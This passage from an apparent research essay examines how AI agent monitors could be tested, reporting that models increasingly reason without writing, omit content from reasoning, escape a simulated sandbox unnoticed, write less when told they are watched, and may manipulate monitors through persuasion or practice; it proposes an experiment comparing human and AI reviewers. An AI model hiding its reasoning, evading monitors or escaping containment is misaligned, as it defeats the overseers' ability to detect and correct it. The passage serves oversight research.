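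monika_j and Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, apply this approach to monitors of agents that companies use internally. They propose six claims, beginning with these:

- **Coverage.** Monitors run in every setting in which the company uses agents internally.
- **Capability.** If a rogue internal deployment occurred, meaning that an agent was operating inside the company outside its control, the monitors would detect it.
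- **Trust.** The monitors are trusted.

The proposal is meant to establish whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident properly. It leaves out containment measures, such as sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach.

Coverage is the easiest of these to check, because evaluators can compare a list of the company's agents with a list of what its monitors read. Capability is harder, because evaluators would mostly have to use staged deployments, which may not represent real ones. Trust needs a more exact definition before a test could disprove it. One possible definition is that a monitor misses harmful actions by the company's own agents no more often than it misses those by other companies' agents of similar ability. Testing this would detect both favouritism and a blind spot that the monitor shares with related models.

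OpenAI has begun a limited trial of outside assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has tentatively agreed to assess them again.

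Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI therefore cannot suppress a report for being critical, but it still controls part of the evidence.

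### Agents are becoming harder to monitor

Even a sound test result can go out of date, because a monitor's miss rate depends on the agent it watches. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

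The institute had forecast a decline in May. Based on interviews with 25 experts, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. It describes written reasoning as the most informative signal available to monitors. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

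凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures from December. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best model could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can work out more without writing. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not show how often models do this without instructions.

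In another test, agents tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure depends on both the model's skill at escaping and the monitor's ability to notice. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

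Tests of this kind are also getting harder to interpret. In 96% of runs in one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Apollo Research found that Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but had less confidence in that result because the model mentioned being tested much more often. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

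凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A developer would therefore have to repeat its tests with each new agent, even if the monitor hadn't changed.

### The missing experiment

Testing the claim that AI monitors resist manipulation better than people requires comparing the two, but the experiments on monitors rarely included people. A direct test would give human and AI reviewers the same records, instructions and question, and randomly vary what the monitored system tells them and how long the record is. Every reviewer would return a verdict and a suspicion score.

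| Condition | Message to the reviewer | Length of record | Human reading time, 430 harmful cases | Human reading time, 2,600 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A neutral note | 2,000 words | 57 hours | 347 hours |
| Persuasion | A tailored explanation | 2,000 words | 57 hours | 347 hours |
| Pressure | A warning about the consequences of raising an alarm | 2,000 words | 57 hours | 347 hours |
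| Screened persuasion | Only the factual claims from the tailored explanation | 2,000 words | 57 hours | 347 hours |
| Length | A neutral note | 30,000 words | 860 hours | 5,200 hours |

The neutral note is needed because any message before a verdict might change the verdict. Harmless cases need messages too, including honest explanations, or reviewers could learn to treat every explanation as a sign of guilt.

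The number of harmful cases follows from the size of the effect that the experiment has to detect. Suppose the miss rate rises from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The harmless cases show whether reviewers have become more lenient or more confused. If they have only become more lenient, false alarms would fall from 1% to 0.36% for the same rise in misses. Detecting that fall takes about 2,600 harmless cases per condition.

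Showing that persuasion affects people more than AI monitors takes a larger sample. If persuasion raised the miss rate from 5% to 15% for people and from 5% to 10% for AI monitors, the experiment would need about 980 harmful cases for each kind of reviewer in each of the two conditions. Testing AI monitors alone would take about 220 harmful cases if persuasion changed 6% of their verdicts from "flag" to "pass" and 1% the other way. Fewer are needed because the same monitor can judge every version of a case in fresh contexts. People would remember a case, so each person should see only one version of it. Each person should still judge cases from every condition, so that differences between strict and lenient people largely cancel out.

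With the numbers in the table, the human reading would take about 7,700 hours, four-fifths of it spent on the long records. At $50 an hour, the reading would cost about $380,000, close to what METR spent on AI models for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Only the AI reviewers could practically read records of 600,000 words, a length at which some AI monitors fail badly.

About one case in seven would be harmful, far more than in real work. People would probably stay more alert than they do on the job, but the higher rate would not affect a monitor that starts each case afresh, so the experiment would overstate how well people do compared with the monitor. A smaller group of reviewers could work through a stream with very few harmful cases to measure the size of this effect.

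The three views of AI monitors predict different results. If monitors lack human weaknesses, persuasion and pressure should increase misses by people but not by monitors. If models learn those weaknesses from human text, both should miss more, and the same messages should work on both. If a monitor's independence depends on how the monitoring is arranged, screening the explanation should bring misses back towards the baseline for both. Researchers should report results for each model separately, since an average could hide the difference between a monitor that is never manipulated and one that usually is.

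A monitored system, or whoever trains it, could practise on a copy of an AI monitor thousands of times, which is impossible with a human inspector. Sending identical messages to people and machines would miss this difference, so the experiment needs a second round in which the writer of the messages is allowed to practise first. In Griffin's tests, practice against other monitors was enough to raise the miss rate sharply.
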